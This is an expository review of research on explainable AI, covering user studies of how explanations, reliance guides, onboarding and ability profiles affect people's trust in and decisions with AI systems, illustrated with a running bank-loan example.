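Models that people can read have not done better, so the unfaithfulness of post-hoc explanations may not be the reason for these results. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model that used either two facts or eight, and that either displayed its calculation or hid it. The displayed calculation was the model itself, so no explanation could have been more faithful. People who saw the calculation of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when they should have. People who could see a model's calculation were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

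Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's recommendation from the effect of the explanation by showing them one at a time. They asked 27 people to solve puzzles by finding the missing panel in a visual pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's recommended answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each.

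| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. A second experiment, with 100 people in five groups, gave a similar result. People without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. The AI was right on 60% of these puzzles, so even the best group did only about as well as a person who accepted every answer.

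In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) suggest why the effects might cancel out. They had 200 people judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half saw SHAP explanations of the advice, and the researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI would make clear mistakes. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Finding it more transparent was directly associated with switching less often from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with trusting the AI's competence more and holding the AI more responsible for the result, and both of these were associated with switching more often. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, so the links between people's impressions and their decisions are correlations and may have other causes.

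DARPA's own summary is more positive. The XAI programme's user studies had 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them guided by a researcher and the rest working on their own. According to Turek's DARPA slides, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for them to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases.

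The last of these findings seems to contradict Bansal's. It could be true in a limited sense, since an explanation can't do much for someone who was going to accept a right answer anyway. But the slides give no effect sizes and don't break the results down by study, so it is hard to give those results much weight against Haag's figures. The preference for explanations is easier to believe and less important, given that people in Eiband's experiment were happy with explanations that had no content.

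### Understanding a system and being satisfied with it

An explanation might improve people's mental models of a system even if it doesn't improve their decisions. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested this with 127 people and a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app considers units of alcohol, body weight, gender, how long the person was drinking, and whether their stomach was full. Participants predicted the app's answer in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each prediction. One group also got a counterfactual explanation (for example, that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit), another got a causal one ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group got no explanation. Everyone then predicted the app's answers in 40 more cases without feedback.

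| | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation, though by less than 5 points. They did not improve predictions significantly more than causal explanations did, but people found them much more satisfying and trusted the app more. The causal group predicted slightly better than the group given no explanation but was, if anything, less satisfied. A designer who compared only satisfaction scores would have concluded that causal explanations were worse than no explanation.

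Telling people what would have changed the result seems to help them understand a system, but it affects how they feel more than what they know. This gives modest support to Miller's claim about contrastive explanations.

The best form of explanation may also depend on the model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the output of a neural network that classified either wines or mushrooms. Some saw a list of weights, some saw rules in a decision tree, and some saw both. Weights helped most with the wines, where the effects of the features could roughly be added up, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where they couldn't. People also found it harder to say what change would alter the output than to predict it. So designers need to study both the model and its users to choose between weights and rules.

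### Answers that are easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person check the answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user has to believe it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

An AI whose answers are easy to check can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who can classify 80% of a set of images correctly alone, and who gets help from an AI that is right about only 10%. If the explanations let the person tell exactly when the AI is right, the person can accept those answers and classify the rest alone, and will be right 82% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

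Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations on maze problems and found that highlighting the path reduced over-reliance on the AI. They think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the value of getting it right. On this view, over-reliance is partly a reasonable response to explanations that take as much work to check as the problem takes to solve. They also found that people checked more when more was at stake, as this view implies.

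Highlighting part of a text can make an AI's answer easy to check in one task and be useless for checking in another. If the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, a user can confirm its answer from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. But highlighting the words of praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

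Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 5 of them, the explanation made the answer easy to check, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone in all 5. They did not do better in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining 3 they did so without needing the explanation. All 29 results fit the idea that explanations help when they make answers easy to check, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations did this.

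Cohen's third experiment suggests that Fok and Weld were slightly wrong about which explanations let people check an AI's answer. They had classed written explanations of LSAT questions as ones that don't. Cohen and colleagues gave ten LSAT questions to 80 people, in four groups of 20, with an AI that answered six of the questions correctly.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
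|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

A gain of 24 points is very large for this field, and people both accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. The expert explanations came from Bansal's study and helped much less. So whether people can check an answer seems to depend on how well the explanation is written, as well as on the type of problem. A logical argument is well suited to checking because the reader can test each step against the question. Even so, people with ChatGPT's explanations failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. The groups were small and none worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether people did better with the AI than they would have alone.

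Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's theory as a general rule, arguing that an explanation can also help by directing people to other information. Learning that a model looked only at present income doesn't let a loan officer check whether a trainee doctor will repay, but it may prompt the officer to think about future pay. This argument is right, but it conflicts less with Fok and Weld than it first appears, because they were asking when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. That is a much higher standard than whether an explanation helps at all.

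The theory implies that explanations can give the bank only limited help. No explanation can let an officer check today whether someone will repay a loan over the next five years, so the officer can check only the facts behind the recommendation. If the explanation lists the applicant's income as $3,000 and the payslip shows $30,000, the officer has caught an error that the recommendation alone would not have revealed.

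### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller, who had earlier argued for contrastive explanations, blames the recommendation itself. He argues that it fixes people's attention on one answer before they have considered the others, and the explanation then supports that answer. Miller compares this to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This isn't strong evidence, because the names favour Prudence and people's preferences have been a poor guide to what helps them.

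Miller's better argument is that ordinary explanations don't fit how people make decisions. A doctor who sees a puzzling symptom thinks of several possible causes and looks for evidence that would support or rule out each one. An ordinary explanation covers why the AI gave its diagnosis. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would show the evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to consider, usually without recommending one. It is meant for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to think about.

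Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact xᵢ, it is

woe(h | xᵢ) = log [ P(xᵢ | h) / P(xᵢ | not h) ]

The fraction compares how common the fact is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. A positive result supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the fact is irrelevant.

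The bank can calculate this from its experiment with 1,000 loans, in which 740 people repaid and 260 defaulted. The hypothesis is that the applicant will repay. The model approved everyone with a high income and nobody with a low one, so the results also show how income relates to repayment. With natural logarithms:

| Fact | Among those who repaid | Among those who defaulted | Weight of evidence |
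|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 74 of 740 (10%) | 226 of 260 (87%) | −2.16 |
| Short history | 140 of 740 (19%) | 60 of 260 (23%) | −0.20 |

An officer considering someone with a low income and a short credit history would see that income is strong evidence against repayment and that credit history adds a little more. The system adds the weights of both pieces of evidence to the starting log odds, log(740/260) = 1.05. With unrounded figures, the total is −1.32, which corresponds to a 21% chance of repayment.

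But in the experiment, 50 of the 100 people with low incomes and short histories repaid. The sum is so inaccurate because adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent once the outcome is known, and here they are not. Among people with low incomes, 50% of those with short histories repaid, compared with 12% of those with long ones, so a short history is a good sign for this applicant, but the display would show it as a bad one. This kind of evidence is about the world as well as the model, so a bank would have to test it against repayment records before letting officers rely on it.

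Le and colleagues tested their system on 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was right about six houses and wrong about the other six. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it supported. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no recommendation.

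| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence without the recommendation | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Showing all the evidence cut over-reliance by about 20 points and raised under-reliance by about 7. People in that group also estimated the likelihood of each price better, and took no longer. In the two groups without a recommendation, "over-reliance" means only that people chose the same wrong price as the model, which some will have done by coincidence.

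Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the model is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong half the time. If people accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates with a model that was right about 90 of 100 houses, those who saw the recommendation would accept about 7 wrong answers and reject about 16 right ones, making 23 mistakes. Those who saw all the evidence would accept about 5 and reject about 22, making 27 mistakes. On these figures, Miller's approach leads to fewer mistakes only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time. But accepting a wrong answer can be much worse than rejecting a right one, as it may be when a doctor misses a cancer.

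In a separate experiment, 95 people wrote down the reasons for their choices. Those who saw the evidence for every price used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had almost equal support. But the evidence could also mislead them. For one house that had sold for a high price, the evidence clearly favored a medium price, and everyone in the group chose it.

### What the results count against

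Of the 29 comparisons on Fok and Weld's list, 18 used explanations that show how much each feature mattered to the model. None of the 18 helped people more than the recommendation and a confidence score would have. This result counts against starting from the computer's model, at least when the aim is to help someone decide whether to follow a recommendation. Even an accurate explanation of how a model weighed the facts doesn't tell people whether it weighed them well. The apartment study is the strongest evidence against this approach, because its models were readable, so the result can't be blamed on unfaithful explanations.

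For a single decision, Fok and Weld go further, arguing that an explanation doesn't need to be faithful if it makes the answer easy to check. A path drawn through a maze is just as useful even if the AI found the way by some other method. The LSAT result fits this, since ChatGPT's explanations of its own answers helped people a great deal although nobody had shown that they described its actual reasoning. This is the one clear exception to the case for faithfulness, and it covers only questions about the world that the user can settle by reading the explanation, not questions about the model.

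Starting from people doesn't always produce better explanations, either. Counterfactuals owe much of their popularity to research on how people explain things, but they did no better than attributions in Haag's analysis. The successful explanations, such as the path through the maze and the quoted sentence about Einstein, came from working out what a person would need to see to check the answer. This approach also starts from people, but it considers the task they are doing rather than the kind of explanation they like.

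Haag's average is evidence against explaining decisions only when the purpose is to help a person choose between following an AI and overruling it. If a confidence score works as well, the bank could give its officers less to read. The average is not evidence against giving explanations to applicants, who don't choose whether to follow the model. Haag's studies didn't measure whether a refused applicant could find an error in their file, win an appeal or get a loan the following year. An engineer looking for a faulty rule is also in a different position from the participants in these studies.

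It is less certain that the average applies to experts. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, often doing unfamiliar tasks. In the worked example, the explanation was valuable because it looked wrong six times as often when the system erred as when it was right. Someone who has never judged a loan application may find every explanation equally convincing, but an experienced loan officer might notice that a stated reason makes no sense for a farmer who is paid once a year.

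## Whether people can be taught what a system does well and badly

The bank's reliance guide takes a minute to learn. It tells officers to follow the model for long credit histories and judge short ones themselves. But the bank could write it only after lending to 1,000 people to see who repaid, and only because the model's failures follow a pattern that an officer can see. For most systems, nobody has found such a pattern. DARPA's XAI programme hoped that explanations would help people find it themselves. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* includes "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" among users' questions, and three of the programme's teams tested whether people could learn the answers from explained decisions. Other researchers have tried telling people the answers directly.

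### Choosing between two drones

Mark Stefik, a co-author of the 2019 list of open issues, worked on COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation) at PARC, a Xerox-owned research company. When the project began, Printed Electronics Now (2017) reported that the system would explain the "learned performance capabilities" of autonomous systems so that people could understand and predict their behaviour. COGLE drew on both the computer's model and the user's needs. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), its explanations used a shared vocabulary of terms people understand and terms the machine can work with.

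*Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes COGLE, a system that explains the behavior of simulated AI-controlled drones delivering supplies to field units in the mountains. For each mission, the user has to decide which of two drones is better. The risks depend on the terrain, the flight decisions and the goals of the mission. COGLE gives the user a "What" narrative that compares what each drone does on the mission, a "Why" narrative that explains the difference by the drones' competencies, and a "Where" display that marks the risks on a map.

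The team identified the competencies by running counterfactual experiments, in which they changed a mission and flew it again. Suppose one drone drops its package safely beside a camp surrounded by tall trees, and the other loses its package in the branches. The researchers could remove the trees and repeat the flight. If both drones now succeed, the trees caused the failure, and COGLE can describe the first drone as able to deliver among trees. This is more reliable than guessing a competency from a single flight, but learning how tall or dense the trees can be takes many more trials.

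In the user study, people saw the explanations after each decision, and the researchers tested whether they got better at judging for themselves which drone suited a mission. The explanations had only a small effect. Participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision. Someone who gets the explanation afterwards has to remember what it revealed about each drone and apply it to a new mission with different mountains and goals, while someone who gets it beforehand only has to judge the current mission. There is some reason to expect this to work, since a map that shows a drone's route crossing a ridge may be as easy to check as a path drawn through a maze. But the recommendation came from looking back on the project, not from comparing explanations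 given before and after. It also changes the aim, since people who get an explanation every time may never learn what the drones can do.

The team also took a step towards finding blind spots by building a demonstration that combined the knowledge of several imperfect AIs. The combined system reached solutions that none of the AIs had found alone. A user who sees such a solution learns something that a drone's own explanations would have left out.

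### Learning from fourteen decisions

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University tested more directly whether explanations of single decisions help people understand the whole system. They recruited 124 people who had never taken a course in AI and had each of them watch an AI agent play a simple war game. The agent controlled a tank and tried to get the highest score, which meant choosing which of several objects on the map to attack, such as enemy forts or friendly cities.

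The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries out actions and receives rewards or penalties. It estimated the future score from each possible action *a* in a situation *s* by adding up estimates for different types of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Each Q_c is the expected score from one type of event, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The agent added these estimates for each action and chose the action with the highest total. One group of participants saw the estimates as bars, one saw saliency maps of what had most influenced the agent's choice, one saw both, and one saw no explanation. The bars were faithful because they showed the numbers the agent had added.

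Participants went through 14 decisions. Each time, they predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation provided. At the end, they described how the agent made its choices. Anderson and colleagues scored these descriptions against four basic facts: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

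Only the people who saw both explanations, saliency maps and reward bars, described the agent significantly better than those who saw none. But there was no evidence that any group became better at predicting the agent as the session went on. The accuracy of their predictions depended mostly on the situation. On three of the decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Those without explanations used simple rules, such as that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. People who saw the reward bars also found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps.

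The most useful result on competence concerns a flaw the researchers had not planted. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked friendly objects at random while exploring during training. The bars displayed these mistaken predictions, yet only eight people showed any sign of noticing the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. The faithful explanation therefore seems to have been necessary for finding the flaw, but most people who had it still missed the flaw.

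The agent also ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy on the map, which people found strange. Many participants expected it to attack a tank threatening a friendly city. The reward bars helped somewhat by showing how little reward the agent predicted from stopping the tank. Such explanations can correct the belief that an agent has the same goals as a person would, but 14 examples were too few to do so for most people.

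### A procedure for finding flaws

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, summarizes the whole series and describes what the group tried next. They wondered whether people had failed to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its world, so they built one that plans ahead. For each decision in a game based on StarCraft II, it builds a tree of possible moves, the enemy's likely replies and the resulting situations. This tree contains the complete rationale for its choice.

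Twenty-two students assessed an agent, half with such a tree and half with an explanation that had no look-ahead. Those with the tree made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the others made 20. But only 9 of the 48 were about a flaw or something confusing. Dodge and colleagues noticed that people were struggling to understand the agent while inventing a method for doing so.

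The US Army had faced a similar problem with its training exercises, and in the 1970s it introduced the after-action review, a structured discussion of what a unit meant to do, what happened and why. The Oregon State group adapted this review for AI. A facilitator first explains the domain and the agent's objective. For each of the agent's decisions, the user considers what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why, and records what can be learned. At the end, the user draws lessons from all the decisions together.

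*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure on 65 people who knew this type of game but had no training in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations of two decisions, which contained ten flaws in the agent's reasoning in total. One flaw was a prediction that the enemy would have two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy's only building for producing them could make just one per round. Another was that the agent estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% after one move and 0.1% after an almost identical one.

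| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten flaws found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched a flaw | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and more people found each of the ten flaws with the review than without it. Khanna and colleagues write that people with the review were almost six times as likely to find any given flaw. That figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger to most readers than it was. The review group found about three times as large a share of the flaws as the other group.

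In AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), Alan Fern of Oregon State recalls that people who explored an AI in their own way had very uneven success, while those who followed a review procedure found more bugs and did so more consistently. This is a large improvement, and the procedure achieved it without changing the explanation. A designer who spends months improving an explanation without considering how people will work through it may be overlooking an easier way to help them.

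Even so, people using the review missed more than three quarters of the flaws, and most of their reports matched none of the ten. Some of those reports may have been reasonable, since the researchers had told participants that anything they thought was a problem counted as one. It is also hard to know which part of the procedure helped, because the review group answered more questions, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another.

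Finding these flaws also doesn't tell a person when to rely on the agent. An impossible prediction about soldiers may hardly ever change what the agent does, or it may make the agent lose every close game. As with the bank's postcode rule, somebody still has to count how often the flaw affects the result.

The experiment is good evidence for combining the two starting points. People could see the flaws only because the explanation came from the agent's own planning, and an account written to sound sensible would have hidden them. But people found more flaws when the researchers also considered how people learn. Dodge and colleagues now regard explanation as a form of education, in which the designer decides what a person should be able to do afterwards and chooses the lesson and test to match. By that standard, the 124-person study taught people something about how the agent worked, but not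 how to predict what it would do.

### Planted failures and stubborn beliefs

A team led by Charles River Analytics, a research company, had more success teaching people when an agent would fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a small StarCraft II game in which a player defends a base with two groups of five marines. The player can control both groups or hand one to an AI. The researchers gave the AI specific weaknesses that made it perform badly in about a third of the attacks. One weakness made it stop attacking whenever the player had an odd number of marines and an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant of the map.

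People played without the AI, then with it, and then again after studying explanations of its actions. After the explanations, they better understood when the AI would do well or badly, made better choices about when to use it, and scored higher. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. Some players also positioned their own marines to draw enemies out of the quadrant where the AI would fail. Measures of reliance would miss this use of knowledge about the AI's competence, because the player changes the conditions so that the AI can succeed, rather than following or overruling it.

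Three features of the study made success more likely. The AI's failures followed exact rules, which real weaknesses often do not. An experimenter also led participants through the explanations, had them read several aloud, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. Finally, the screen included a graph of the AI's predictions of its own performance. The graph described the AI's competence directly, so the explanations of individual actions may not account for all of the success. An earlier attempt with a more complicated version of the game had gone poorly, and Druce and colleagues concluded that nobody could fully explain such an agent's behaviour to a beginner in about an hour.

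Participants also came with beliefs that were hard to change. They had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and were used to commercial game AI, which designers tune to behave as players expect. After a few obvious failures, some called the AI terrible and were reluctant to use it at all. Others understood a correct explanation but still rejected it, because no human would fail that way. People also described the AI as scared or overwhelmed when it was following a simple rule, such as attacking the nearest enemy.

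This result is awkward for designers who start from how people explain things to each other. Miller expected people to see human traits in machines and to want explanations in the same terms. These players did see human traits in the AI, which misled them about when it would fail. An explanation that described the AI as afraid would have fit their view of it better but taught them less about when it would fail.

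Sometimes a system has little competence for people to learn about. Before the StarCraft study, the same team had trained an agent to play Amidar, an old arcade game in which the player moves around a board avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to be good at dodging enemies. But when the researchers used their explanation software to examine how it would have acted in slightly different situations, the results made no sense. They spent a long time looking for a fault in the software before they suspected the agent. When they removed enemies, moved the player, or marked part of the board as already visited, the agent's score collapsed, because it had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met.

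A person watching ordinary games would have concluded that the agent had learned how to avoid enemies. It is more accurate to say that it plays well from the positions it has practised. Researchers discovered this through experiments broadly similar to COGLE's, in which they change one thing and run the system again. Such experiments can show either that a system has a general skill or that it lacks one.

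### Telling people the rule

If the designer already knows where a system fails, the simplest plan is to tell people. Whether they can remember and use the information depends partly on the kind of failure. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with an imaginary factory, where an AI judged whether objects were defective and people decided whether to accept its judgements. The researchers varied how many features of an object someone had to consider to know that the AI would be wrong, and how consistently it was wrong when those features were present. People worked better with the AI when its errors depended on fewer features and happened more consistently.

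The bank's model does well on one of these properties and badly on the other. Its weakness depends on a single feature, credit history, but the model is wrong about only 30% of people with short histories and also about 6% of those with long ones. If an officer eventually learns the true outcomes for ten applicants of each kind, there is about a 12% chance that the model will have made no more mistakes on the short histories than on the long ones, and the officer will have seen no sign of the weakness. Reading the two percentages in a guide avoids this problem.

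A designer could therefore prefer a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes are easier to learn. Druce and colleagues also suggest, from their own work, that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one. This conflicts with the usual practice of choosing the model with the highest score. A company would need to measure people and models together to know when easier-to-learn mistakes are worth the lower accuracy.

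In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of a reliance guide. They did this because, when they asked people in an earlier study to describe for themselves the kinds of case in which an AI was much better or worse than a human, only half did so correctly. That half performed significantly better at the task.

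The method, IntegrAI, needs records of how people decide alone and of when they rely on the AI. It searches for groups of similar cases in which people's present habits lead to mistakes. The value of teaching a rule R̂ about a group of cases N is

G = Σ [ loss under the person's present habit − loss under R̂ ]

where the sum covers the cases in N. Counting each mistake as a loss of 1, the bank's experiment gives these results:

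| Officer's present habit | Gain from "judge short histories yourself" | Gain from "follow the model for long histories" |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 16 | 0 |
| Never follows the model | 0 | 48 |

So the two officers need different lessons, although the facts about the model are the same for both. The calculation resembles model reconciliation, except that it corrects a person's actions instead of their beliefs.

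Once IntegrAI has found a group, a language model describes it in words. The program then looks for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside the group that don't, and has the language model revise the description. People learn the finished rules in a training session that Mozannar and colleagues call onboarding, by analogy with the lessons people take before operating a machine.

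When people worked with an AI to spot traffic lights in noisy images taken from a car, onboarding raised their accuracy by 5.2%. It had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. Without onboarding, showing people a recommendation on each question about whether to use the AI made them do worse.

Everyone in both tasks also received a card with information about human and AI performance, so the gain on traffic lights came on top of being told the general figures. This makes it a fair test of whether knowing about particular groups of cases helps people. The results may have differed between the tasks because a driver can easily see that a picture is dark or blurred, while it is harder to tell which sort of academic question the AI tends to get wrong. But the tasks also differed in many other ways.

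*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, a 2023 paper by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, tested a simpler approach, which was to tell people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The 225 participants judged fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was better. However, Mozannar and colleagues point out that both the AI and the descriptions were simulated. The experiments show that people can use a correct description, but they didn't test how to find one for a real system.

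Testing each description on people takes time and money. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) offers a way to narrow down which descriptions to test. The researchers studied the strategies people use to reason from an AI's explanations and built computer models of users from them. These models matched people's decisions better than standard machine learning stand-ins did, and the researchers used them to explore questions that would be expensive to study with real participants. CoAX covers explanations that score the importance of each feature, not descriptions of competence, but the same approach might show which of several rules an officer is likely to misapply.

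### What people expect of language models

The bank's model does one task, so a guide to it can be short. If the bank's staff also use a language model to draft letters, summarise contracts and answer questions about tax, nobody can list every kind of task in advance, and the staff will have to guess what the model does well and badly from the answers they have seen.

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these guesses in 2024, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing whether another was answered correctly. People generalised in fairly regular ways, which a program could learn to predict. For example, we reasonably expect someone who can explain a tax treaty to be able to add up a column of figures, because everyone we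 have met who could do the first could also do the second. But a language model's abilities may not follow the same pattern.

The researchers found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. When a model answers more questions correctly, people have more reason to trust it on others, including some it will get wrong. The models they studied are well out of date, and newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes, so the size of the effect may have changed. But the finding shows that a higher average score does not guarantee better results in use, because people choose what to ask.

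People also judge a language model by how its answers read. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, taken from the probabilities it computes. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Similarly, users of the nutrition app trusted empty explanations as much as informative ones.

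Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations so that they expressed more doubt when the model's computed confidence was low. People's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This combines both starting points well, because the designer takes a fact from the computation and puts it in a form that people already know how to read. But it helps with only one answer at a time, and only as far as the model's confidence predicts whether that answer is right. Someone could use such a system for months without learning which topics it is weak on.

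Admitting ignorance is also a skill, and current models differ greatly in it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that lets models decline to answer. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as how often it guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October 2026, gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November, gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

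It would be easy to misread these figures as the share of answers that are wrong. Consider two imaginary models that each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong guesses | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% |
| Model B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |

Model A guesses five times as often when it lacks the answer, but its answers are slightly more likely to be right because it has the answer more often. A person deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last column. The guessing rate is more relevant to someone who plans to ask about obscure subjects, where even a model with broad knowledge will often lack the answer. A company that gave its staff only one of these numbers could easily mislead them.

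### Ability profiles

Testing every task is impossible, so some researchers describe a model by abilities that many tasks require. Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed a system for doing this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as reasoning and specialised knowledge, and had a language model rate the questions in 63 tasks. They then examined how well 15 language models performed as the demands rose.

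A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A simplified version of the relation is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where *a* is the model's ability, *d* is the demand of the question and *k* sets how sharply success falls as questions get harder. When the demand equals the ability, the chance is 50%. With k = 2, a question one level easier gives an 88% chance, and one a level harder gives 12%. A real question makes several demands at once, so a prediction has to combine the scales.

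Zhou and colleagues found that they could use the ratings to predict whether a model would get a particular question right. This worked better than methods without such scales, especially on kinds of task not used to fit the predictions. With an ordinary benchmark, such as a law exam, a score of 80% is little help in predicting how well a model will draft a contract, but people can apply a profile to any task that somebody can rate.

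The bank's staff still couldn't use a profile of 18 numbers in their heads. They would have to judge how much reasoning or background knowledge their question requires, and the people who most need help with a question often can't judge its difficulty well. It would make more sense for software to rate the question and show a warning such as "Models like this one get about 60% of such questions right." An experiment of the sort Cabrera and Mozannar ran could test whether people would then rely on the model more appropriately. Until someone runs it, the profile is a promising measure of the model's competence but not yet an explanation of it.

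### When the model changes

Everything that people learn about a system's competence can go out of date with an update. Imagine that the bank replaces its model with a more accurate one:

| | Right, long history | Right, short history | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 752 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 89.2% |
| New model | 720 of 800 | 190 of 200 | 91.0% |
| Old model, with the old guide | 752 | 156 | 90.8% |
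| New model, with the old guide | 720 | 156 | 87.6% |

An officer who still relies on their own judgment for short histories ignores the new model where it has become strong and follows it where it has become weaker. As a result, the bank's decisions have got worse even though the model has improved. An officer who knew nothing about the old model's weaknesses and followed every recommendation would have made better decisions after the change.

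Bansal and colleagues examined this danger in a second paper from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the bank's case it is at most 96.4%, because the new model makes at least 32 mistakes on long histories that the old one did not. They found that ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates, and proposed penalising new mistakes more heavily during training. That protects what people have learned but can reduce accuracy, so the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for existing users.

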